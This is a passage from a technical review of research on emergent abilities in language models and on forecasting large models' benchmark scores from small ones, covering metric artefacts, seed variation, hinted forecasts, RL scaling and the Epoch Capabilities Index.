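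Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation a year earlier. They measured loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. They still thought the explanation was incomplete, because partial credit doesn't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution suddenly become better than chance, and because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where there is no long answer over which errors could compound. The Brier score results are the main reply to the point about classification, so whether the scoring explanation covers those tasks depends largely on whether the results hold up.

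### A tipping point in loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks after about every 43 billion tokens of training. The scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against compute.

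Scores on eight of the benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a set of Chinese exam questions called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Du and colleagues describe the pattern with a rule for the score above chance:

zero if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

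Here L is the loss, η is the tipping point and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. The curve bends at η but does not jump, and scores differ widely among the models beyond that point, so a step model would also misdescribe it. A forecaster who had only models with losses above 2.2 would have no trend to extrapolate.

A fixed tipping point in loss doesn't give a fixed threshold in compute. Even the model with 1.5 billion parameters passed the tipping point, and by the formula C ≈ 6ND its entire training took 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Wei and colleagues put the jump on MMLU at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, more than ten times as much. The tipping point of 2.2 isn't universal either, because loss also depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

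Du and colleagues then checked whether the choice of metric caused the tipping point. On MMLU and C-Eval, the probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, started improving earlier, but they argue that this was not learning. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options. A model that always puts all its confidence in option A gets 1.5 on average, and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without getting any better at answering the questions. Only scores below 0.75 are better than guessing, and the models did not reach them before the tipping point.

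They suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA. Judging by the size of the numbers, Schaeffer's team seems to have divided each Brier score by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks in their chart. Either way, the general objection is sound. A score can improve smoothly while the ability it is supposed to measure stays at zero, and this considerably weakens the Brier score results.

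The evidence for a tipping point is stronger for multiple choice than for mathematics. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on MMLU and C-Eval. They scored GSM8K by whether the final answer was exactly right after several steps of working, so compounding errors could still explain some of the flat stretch there. RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, improved from the beginning, which counts against the possibility that the models were simply learning to answer lettered questions when their loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues think the four late benchmarks are just harder.

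### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A benchmark's average score can stay flat while scores on groups of its questions change a lot. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) collected results from 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty. For each question, they rescaled a model's probabilities for the answer options to add up to 1, then squared the difference between the right option's probability and 1. They defined a question's difficulty as the average of this squared error across models below the emergence threshold, which they identified by eye.

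Wu and Lo found two trends, to varying degrees, on all six tasks they examined. On the hardest questions, models got worse with scale before they got better, a U shape. On the easiest, they improved, got worse for a while and then improved steadily. Suppose the easy half of a test goes from 40% to 50%, 45% and 65% over four model sizes, while the hard half goes from 20% to 10%, 15% and 35%. The average is 30%, 30%, 30% and 50%, so performance appears flat and then jumps. Zhao, in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also warns that averaging over easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold.

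Models with partial knowledge can do worse than guessing on some hard questions. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is "cold to hot without external energy", but models trained with less than about 3 × 10^22 FLOP gave it an average probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right if the question did not contain "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but doesn't account for the negation will tend to favour that wrong answer.

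Part of the pattern could come from the way Wu and Lo sorted the questions. The smallest models are close to guessing on everything, so differences in measured difficulty come largely from somewhat bigger models. Questions that these models happen to get wrong end up in the hard group, where they will appear to do worse than the smallest models. Sorting the questions with half of the models and plotting the trend for the other half would be a good check. Shared mistakes like the one about heat suggest that selection doesn't explain the whole decline, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

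Switching from accuracy to a continuous score removed the jump on Persian question-answering, but on MMLU and arithmetic the continuous score still rose sharply beyond the threshold. Wu and Lo found opposing trends on easy and hard questions in all three tasks, and they apply their explanation to each. For Persian question-answering, though, the smooth rise in the continuous score suggests that the scoring rule also played a part.

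### The luck of the training run

Nearly every chart of capability against scale shows a single training run at each model size. A number called the seed determines a run's random starting parameters and the random order in which it reads its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated their runs with hundreds of seeds. On a counting task, one seed produced a sudden jump as the models grew and another produced a nearly straight rise, with the same data and settings.

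They studied addition most closely, training small models on numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high. The average accuracy rose much more gradually, because the change was mostly in the share of runs in the successful group.

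If q is the probability that a run succeeds, s the average score of a successful run and f that of a failed one, the average score over all runs is

q·s + (1 − q)·f

If s = 80%, f = 5% and q is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 at five model sizes, the average score rises in a straight line from 12.5% to 72.5%. A developer who trains one model of each size won't see that line, because each model scores either 5% or 80%. In 57% of cases the five results will show one clean jump, which could come between any two neighbouring sizes, and in most of the others they will go up and down. A curve fitted to the average predicts the average score across many models correctly, but at the middle size it is off by 37.5 points for every individual model. A step model with a fixed threshold would do no better. The useful forecast for a single run is the probability that it succeeds.

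Zhao and colleagues still found two groups of runs when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the split. Variation between seeds doesn't account for every threshold, though. With one or two layers, none of the models could handle the longer numbers with any seed. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. Three layers seems to be a real minimum for this task, but someone with a single run per size would probably have placed the threshold higher.

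For a test closer to ordinary language models, they took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training with 80 random seeds. When 10% of the new training data was MMLU questions, some versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to 0% on MMLU because they didn't answer in the required format, and the others scored 25% or more. The split also appeared in the loss on the test questions and was statistically significant (p < 0.001). All 80 versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. In a similar experiment, the loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer tracking only that loss would not have noticed that some runs had failed.

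Scale can even widen the differences between models of the same size. In another experiment, models learned to turn sentences into questions from examples that fitted two grammatical rules. Three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

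Retraining a frontier model even twice to compare seeds would be extremely expensive, so nobody knows how often this happens at the largest scales. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) extends the evidence to Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate versions from throughout training. Abilities in these models emerged randomly across both seeds and training steps. These abilities depended on a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The researchers could produce the abilities before they arose naturally by overwriting those heads' activity.

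Sudden learning of this kind is compatible with smooth scaling laws. If a model learns thousands of small skills abruptly but at different times, its average loss can still fall smoothly, while its score on a benchmark that depends on one or two of those skills can jump.

### Practice for the test

*Training on the test task confounds evaluation and emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) raises another concern. Training on the test task means practising the kind of question that a benchmark contains, even if none of the actual questions leaks. If larger models also get more of this practice, a chart of scores against compute will make the effect of practice look like an effect of scale.

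The Qwen2.5 experiment suggests how large the effect can be. The model size was fixed at 0.5 billion parameters. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the new training data, most of the 80 versions scored close to zero. When the share was above 20%, all of them scored around chance or better. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake this for a sudden gain from scale. The same risk affects the open models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, because its compute axis ignored post-training, where much of the practice takes place.

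### Which jumps survive

GPT-3's jump in arithmetic is the clearest artefact of threshold scoring, since it disappeared when researchers rescored the same outputs. The jump in Persian question-answering looks like another. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice grade are doubtful cases, because the smooth improvement in its Brier score may only mean that the model became less confident in its wrong answers.

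MMLU performance still rises late under different scoring methods in two sets of models, one from Du and colleagues and one from Wu and Lo. The split between successful and failed runs in Zhao and colleagues' experiments also remains when the scoring changes. It is still unclear whether the same is true of Word in Context, because PaLM was not open to outside researchers when Schaeffer's team ran its tests.

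Whether arithmetic ability appears suddenly with scale is less settled than the GPT-3 result suggests. Wu and Lo used multiple-choice arithmetic questions and still found a sharp rise after switching to a continuous score. Their 56 models came from different developers and had different training data, while Schaeffer's came from one family. The results could differ because of the task format or the models, so the claim that arithmetic is emergent is too broad to be simply true or false.

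There is no good estimate of how many reported jumps are real. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade account for 92% of the strongest BIG-Bench jumps. Zhao and colleagues, citing Schaeffer's paper, describe the other 8% as still emergent. But those jumps appeared under other metrics, some of which are also nonlinear, and nobody had shown that they would persist under a better metric.

Researchers can also be too quick to call a sudden jump an artefact. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) tested nine AI systems on six questions that each required two numbers, with credit only if both were right. Eight systems scored zero and the strongest got all six. The paper attributes this to the scoring, since a system that gets each number right with probability s gets both right with probability s². But if the questions are independent,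 a system is more likely than not to score zero only when s is below 0.33, and to get all six only when s is above 0.94. Squaring can exaggerate a large difference in s, but it can't turn a small improvement into a jump this big.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also concludes that the choice of metric explains only some cases. Sharp changes have also been found in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao advises trusting a claim of emergence more if it holds across different metrics, groups of questions and prompts, and if someone can identify a mechanism.

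### The score that matters to a user

A smooth score may track progress well and still miss what people want from a model. Someone who needs a ten-digit account number to make a payment can't use one with only nine correct digits. Similarly, a program may have to run to be useful, and some cyber attacks need every step to succeed. Edit distance also treats every digit alike, although in a four-digit sum a wrong first digit can put the answer out by thousands and a wrong last digit by at most nine. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that human judgement might itself have thresholds.

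So a jump in usefulness can be real even when the jump in the score is an artefact. Suppose a business will use a system only if it gets 95% of ten-token answers completely right. By the p^10 rule, a token error rate of 1% gives 90%, and a rate of 0.5% gives just over 95%. Token accuracy improves by only half a percentage point, but that is enough to meet the business's requirement.

A forecaster can predict the smooth score and then convert it into the useful one, but the conversion magnifies errors. If the forecast for p is 0.90 and the true value could be from 0.88 to 0.92, the share of correct ten-token answers could be from 28% to 43%. For a task with 100 steps, raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the success rate from 13% to 37%.

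The conversion also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is not strictly true. A model that gets 90% of tokens right might make one mistake in every ten-token answer and so get no whole answer right. Or it might get every token wrong in one answer out of ten and make no mistakes in the rest, so that 90% of its whole answers are right. The p^10 rule gives 35% in both cases. Forecasters therefore need some whole-answer results to calibrate the conversion, and these are hard to get from small models that score zero. In the invented example, the smallest model gets 0.03% of answers right, so a test would need about 9,000 questions to produce an average of three correct answers.

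## Predicting a large model's test scores from small ones

A smooth curve is most valuable to a developer who can fit it to small, cheap models and predict a large model's score before paying to train it. The fair way to test such a prediction is on a large model left out of the fit. The best such forecasts have come within a few percentage points of the actual score. However, researchers usually chose which tasks to forecast, and on many tasks the small models' scores show no clear trend to extend.

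### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI published the best-known example in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It first predicted GPT-4's loss on a body of internal code that was not in the training data. It fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of smaller models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and the final loss was very close to it.

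For a practical skill, OpenAI chose HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems on which a solution counts only if it passes the problem's tests. This time the smaller models had at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI recorded the forecast before training finished. It extrapolated the logarithm of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself:

−(average of ln p) = α·C^(−k)

Here p is the share of a model's attempts at one problem that pass, the average runs over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Suppose the left side is 2.0 for a model with one ten-thousandth of the target's compute and 1.4 for a model with one thousandth. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by 0.7, so three more increases bring it to 0.48 for the target. The typical pass rate, e raised to minus that number, rises from 14% to 25% and then to 62% for the target.

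The logarithm of zero is undefined, so this method works only if every model solves every problem at least once in a large number of attempts. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, about 9% of the set, and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It plotted only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

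OpenAI also acknowledged that some abilities were hard to predict. In one task, hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of its outcome. Earlier models did worse at this as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI published no advance forecasts for the bar exam or MMLU. Nobody outside the company could repeat the HumanEval forecast, because OpenAI reported compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

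### From compute to loss to accuracy

Many researchers now make the forecast in two steps. The first uses the power law with a floor to predict ℓ, the model's loss on the correct answers to a task. The second converts ℓ into accuracy with a sigmoid:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(s·ℓ − b))

Here s sets the steepness and b the position. The first step can use small models whose accuracy is still flat. The second step needs models with a wide range of accuracies, but they don't have to share an architecture.

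Converting loss to accuracy can magnify errors, as it can with the share of whole answers that are right. At 50% accuracy, a small error in the loss changes the accuracy by s/4 times as much. If s is 10, an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the forecast by 5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, but by only 0.6 points at 97%. So the method is least reliable for an ability that is improving quickly.

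Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) reported a very accurate two-step forecast in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They mainly studied models that gain layers partway through training. They fitted the two steps to eight standard models and seven growing ones, then trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters using 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, eight times the most compute used for any model in the fit.

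The forecast was for the model's score on CORE, an average over 22 tasks, scaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The forecast was 0.3837 and the model scored 0.3865, an error of about 0.3 percentage points. Chen and colleagues give the model's score a margin of 0.0015, but this covers only the effect of changing the worked examples in the prompts, not the error in the forecast.

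The researchers fitted only 17 of the 22 tasks. They dropped a task if the largest standard model scored less than two points above chance, or if scores did not rise consistently with training. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, met both conditions for exclusion. The researchers estimated the full CORE score by multiplying the average of the 17 tasks by 0.869. This implies that the five dropped tasks average about 42% of the score on the other 17, and the forecast assumes that the same ratio holds for the larger model. Averaging also lets errors on different tasks cancel out, so a close match on the total doesn't mean that every task's forecast was close.

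The two types of model shared the sigmoids but had separate curves of loss against compute. According to the fitted curves, a standard model would need about 1.8 times as much compute to reach the 7.4-billion-parameter model's loss on ordinary text. A single curve would have overestimated the growing models' loss or underestimated the standard models' loss.

### How many tasks follow a simple trend

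Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often test scores have a regular relationship with loss. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and looked for a close fit to a simple trend, a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss. They found one on 18 tasks, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five kinds of irregular scaling:

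- Inverse: scores get worse as the loss improves.
- Nonmonotonic: scores change direction, for example rising and then falling.
- Noisy: scores improve overall but scatter widely around the trend.
- Trendless: scores have no visible relationship with the loss.
- Breakthrough: scores stay flat and then rise steeply, as on a sigmoid.

The 39% figure is the share of tasks whose curves have a regular shape, not the success rate of forecasts. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites it as evidence that most such fits fail to extrapolate, but a classification of shapes can't show that. A sigmoid might predict some of the breakthrough tasks if the fit included models beyond the bend, and a regular trend among small models could still break at a larger scale.

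The shape also depended on the text used to measure the loss. The researchers compared models trained on two large collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a short description. With loss measured on C4, both sets of models lay on the same curve. When the researchers plotted the same scores against the same models' loss on code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 appeared to do much better, even at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, the same switch reversed which training collection looked better.

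Differences between experiments also affected the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those of a second study on ten tasks that both had used, and found different trends on three. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, had a nonmonotonic trend in Gadre's study and a regular one in the other. Gadre's version had fewer answer options, and the set-ups differed in other ways. BoolQ seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Some tasks that look irregular may therefore show a regular trend when tested on a wider range of models.

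Poor tuning can hide a trend even in the loss. Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how large a change each training step makes. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves on models with up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each scale. With 64, the scaling law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 for an accurate one.

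Small models are harder to tune than large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would have a 28% chance of finding a combination that good for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. A researcher who makes the same small number of tries at every scale will tend to underestimate the small models more, so part of the apparent benefit of scale will come from easier tuning. Lourie and colleagues advise caution even when extrapolating from well-tuned models, because extrapolation compounds small errors.

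### Why scores near zero give no trend

Forecasting is harder when all the small models fail the test. Van Adrichem and colleagues studied this with Delphi, a family of open models trained with 12 amounts of compute, from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%. The model trained with 10^23 FLOP scored 25.9%.

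The standard method fits a sigmoid that runs from 0% to 100% directly to such scores. Small differences between the small models' scores can then change the forecast greatly. Suppose two models trained with 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP score 1.0% and 1.2%. The sigmoid through those points predicts about 2% at 10^23 FLOP. If they score 0.5% and 2.0% instead, it predicts 58%. All four scores are so low that the differences could come from chance in training or the choice of test questions.

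The standard fit put the largest model's score 13 points too low when it used Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOP, and 12 points too low when it included models of up to 10^22 FLOP. The caption of the paper's opening figure describes the standard fit as overshooting, but it refers to a fit on only the three smallest models, which used less than 2 × 10^19 FLOP, at least 5,600 times less than the target. Both descriptions can be true, because the direction of the error can easily change when the fit adds a few more scores close to zero.

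The error was even larger for post-trained Qwen2.5 models. The standard fit to the two smallest models predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100% on AIME, a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

The two-step method doesn't solve this problem by itself. Its predictions for Delphi were off by 16 to 24 points, because the second step has to fit a sigmoid to the same near-zero accuracies. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried adding 11 stronger models from outside the family. This gave a good sigmoid, but the Delphi model trained with 10^23 FLOP lay near its steepest part, where small errors in the predicted loss become large errors in accuracy. A developer training the most capable model in the world would have no stronger models to add.

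### Restoring a trend with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues made the test easier by degrees, so that even small models could score above zero. They call the amount of help the hint level, H, and H = 0 is the original test. They gave the help in three ways:

- Truncation shows the model the first part of a correct solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden at random, and H is the fraction left visible.
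- Logit mixing uses a stronger "teacher" model. Before choosing each token, a model gives every possible token a score called a logit. The method multiplies the teacher's logits by H, adds them to the small model's and picks the next token from the combined scores.

Accuracy rose smoothly with H for every model. With half the words of the solution visible, all the Delphi models with at least 9 × 10^18 FLOP scored above 7%, although without hints scores stayed near the floor until 10^22 FLOP. More help had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers describe both with one formula, the floored sigmoid:

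S(C, H) = max(F, B + (U − B)·σ(β₁·log₁₀ C + β₂·H + β₃)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

F is the lowest score the formula allows, U is the ceiling, and B is the bottom of the sigmoid. If B is below F, the score stays at F until the sigmoid rises above it, at the emergence point. β₁ and β₂ are the effects of compute and hints, and β₃ sets the position of the curve. The score bends at the threshold without jumping, as in the rule Du and colleagues proposed for loss.

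The emergence point is where B + (U − B)·σ(z) = F, which gives z = ln((F − B)/(U − F)). Since z = β₁·log₁₀ C + β₂·H + β₃, each additional unit of hint H divides the compute C needed to reach that point by 10^(β₂/β₁). With a large enough hint, small models can reach it.

Here is an invented example with F = 2.5%, B = 0, U = 90%, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 4 and β₃ = −47.

| Compute (FLOP) | No hint | H = 1 | H = 2 |
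|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 24% |
| 10^20 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 66% |
| 10^21 | 2.5% | 24% | 86% |
| 10^22 | 4.3% | 66% | 89% |
| 10^23 | 24% | 86% | 90% |

Suppose a forecaster has only the first two rows and knows from stronger hints that the ceiling is 90%. The column without hints shows no trend. But at H = 2, the score rises from 24% to 66%, so z rises from −1 to 1 and β₁ is 2. At 10^20 FLOP, going from H = 1 to H = 2 raises z from −3 to 1, so β₂ is 4. The forecaster can start from z = 1 at 10^20 FLOP and H = 2, subtract 8 to remove two levels of hint, and add 6 for three more tenfold steps in compute. The result is z = −1, or 24%, the correct score at 10^23 FLOP without a hint.

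The calculation assumes that hints have the same effect all the way down to H = 0. The small models' scores can't be used to check this because they are flat there. If the forecaster had estimated β₂ as 4.4, only 10% too high, the forecast would have been 13% instead of 24%.

Making a test easier doesn't necessarily restore the trend. As a control, the researchers considered a "hint" that replaces the model's answer with the correct one with probability H. Two models that score zero without help will both score 50% at H = 0.5, even if one is much closer to solving the problems. They proved that hinted scores cannot improve any forecast if they depend only on H and the unhinted score. A useful hint has to help the better model more, or help it at a lower hint level, before either model can solve the problems alone.

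### How accurate the hinted forecasts were

Logit mixing with Delphi models trained on at most 10^20 FLOP gave a forecast within 3 points of the 10^23 FLOP model's actual GSM8K score of 25.9%. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with the correct solutions in its prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the forecast with nine sets of small models and found an average error of 3.3 points. The largest error, 6.6 points, came from models trained with no more than 0.03% of the target model's compute.

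Averaging over several training runs was important for this result. At most of the smaller amounts of compute, there were three models with different random seeds. When the researchers used only the original model at each amount, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points. A forecast with a good formula can therefore still fail because one or two small runs were lucky or unlucky. The large model being predicted was also a single run, so luck in that run could explain part of the remaining error.

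The researchers also tested truncation and masking on four families of models with further training, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. For these families, they measured scale by number of parameters, not training compute. Across these families and Delphi, hinting reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. On Qwen2.5, the standard fit was off by 88 points, while the average of the truncation and masking forecasts was off by 3.

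On Delphi, that average was much more accurate than either forecast alone. When the target had more than ten times the compute of the largest fitted model, the masking forecast was much too low and the truncation forecast was much too high, so their errors largely cancelled. The method does not guarantee that the errors will cancel for other models and tests.

The comparison also favours hints in some ways. The main results leave out cases where every model already scored above zero without help, and the standard fit would probably do better on those. Van Adrichem and colleagues also chose the floored sigmoid after studying scores from complete families, including the largest models, which they left out only when estimating the formula's parameters. A forecast registered before anyone trains the target model, like OpenAI's for HumanEval, would be a stricter test.

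Hints require correct solutions with reasoning a model can follow, and these will be harder to obtain for problems at the limit of what experts can do. The researchers suggest that hinting could help safety teams anticipate dangerous capabilities, but they didn't test it on any. For a long task such as a cyber attack, a hint could replay part of a successful attempt and let the model finish it.

### Forecasting the rest of a training run

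A developer may also want to know how much a model will improve with further training. This is easier than predicting the performance of a larger model because the model's size stays the same. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) makes this prediction using expert solutions, which the model only has to read. At each token of a solution, the researchers measured how well the model predicted the expert's token, for example whether it was among the model's five most probable choices. They combined 10 such measurements with 8 ways of weighting the tokens, giving 80 possible proxy metrics.

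They tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released versions from throughout its training. For each of ten benchmarks, they chose a proxy using only early versions and fitted a curve that predicts accuracy from the proxy over the first 80,000 training steps. They then compared the curve's prediction with the score after 1.4 million steps, which is about 18 times as much compute. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a curve based on ordinary loss and 5.5 for a sigmoid based on compute.

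The proxy's advantage varied a lot between benchmarks, and it had the smallest error on only five of the ten. On HellaSwag it missed by 0.3 of a point, while the loss-based curve missed by 9.4. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the proxy missed by 6.9 points and the compute-based sigmoid was almost exactly right. All three HellaSwag curves had fitted the early data well, with R² above 0.9, so which forecast would fail could not be predicted from the fit.

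A real forecast would also have to predict the proxy's value at the end of training. The researchers tested this prediction separately, on harder benchmarks. They fitted power laws to the proxies over the first 350,000 training steps and extrapolated to about four times as much compute, with an average error of 3% of each proxy's range. A forecast that combined the two predictions would contain both errors.

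Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of it for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the compute for the model's initial training. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted this curve to the share of problems that a model solves:

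R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

On a logarithmic compute axis, this is the same sigmoid as for benchmark scores, with the starting score R₀ as its floor and A as its ceiling. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B controls the steepness.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extrapolated it to 100,000. They also used the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger mixture-of-experts model's run to forecast its scores at 45,000. In both cases the measured scores closely followed the forecast. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because the early data made the curves less stable.

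A forecast over one doubling of compute is a demanding test only if the model is still improving quickly. With B = 2, doubling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 80% of its possible gain. Doubling it from four times C_mid takes the model only from 94% to 98%, so even a forecast of no change would be nearly right.

The curve also helps compare training methods, because the method that leads early may have a lower ceiling. Small batches of problems gave better results at first, but larger batches overtook them. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Three repeated runs of the same method suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 on the ceiling, so smaller differences between methods could be chance.

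Each curve applies to one model and one set of training data. The larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute, which a curve fitted to the smaller model alone could not have predicted. The validation problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on other mathematics tests tended to rise with the validation scores, but Khatri and colleagues did not establish how closely the forecasts apply to those tests.

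## Has progress accelerated? One trend line or two classes of model

A developer can forecast from small models because it knows how much compute each one used, but outsiders usually don't know this for frontier models. In one of Epoch AI's tables, 18 of 33 models have no figure for training compute. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the table gives about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a tenfold range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Researchers therefore plot frontier models against release date.

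Training compute has also become a worse guide to capability. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released a little over five months earlier, although it was better at many useful tasks. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the training compute of the one before, and on that pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training alone. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than seven times as much as GPT-5, yet it scores about three points lower on Epoch AI's capability index.

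The main reason is reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers spent around 100 times as much compute on pre-training, the initial training on text, as on post-training, which is everything afterwards. They then found ways to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many intermediate tokens before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimated that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched by one with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. OpenAI was short of time and compute for experiments, so it probably scaled up post-training on a smaller model.

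Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer, which training compute doesn't include. And if a large model writes training text for a small one, it isn't obvious whether the large model's compute should count towards the small one's total. Using release dates instead avoids these problems.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

A long trend needs a score that doesn't run into the ceiling of one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who answered different questions. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

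score(m, b) = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)), where σ is the sigmoid function used for hinted scores

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, both in the same units. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is high if a small gain in capability changes the score a lot.

Ho and colleagues put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Here are the scores the formula gives for three invented benchmarks with a slope of 3.

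| Benchmark difficulty | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 2.2 | 24% | 79% |
| 3.2 | 1.5% | 16% |

The same difference in capability adds 2, 56 or 15 points, depending on the test.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. Suppose both tests have a slope of 3, and model A scores 50% on one while model B scores 50% on the other, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of its test. Model C scores 73% on A's test and 27% on B's, which puts its capability a third of a unit above the difficulty of A's test and a third of a unit below that of B's. B's test is therefore two thirds of a unit harder than A's, and B is two thirds of a unit more capable than A.

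Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once to 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The data don't determine the zero point or the size of a unit, because shifting every capability and difficulty by the same amount leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both for the published index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which makes one of Ho and colleagues' units about 24 ECI points. Because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, a model's score can move slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

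The formula assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. The predictions were still fairly good on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, where the average R² was 0.81.

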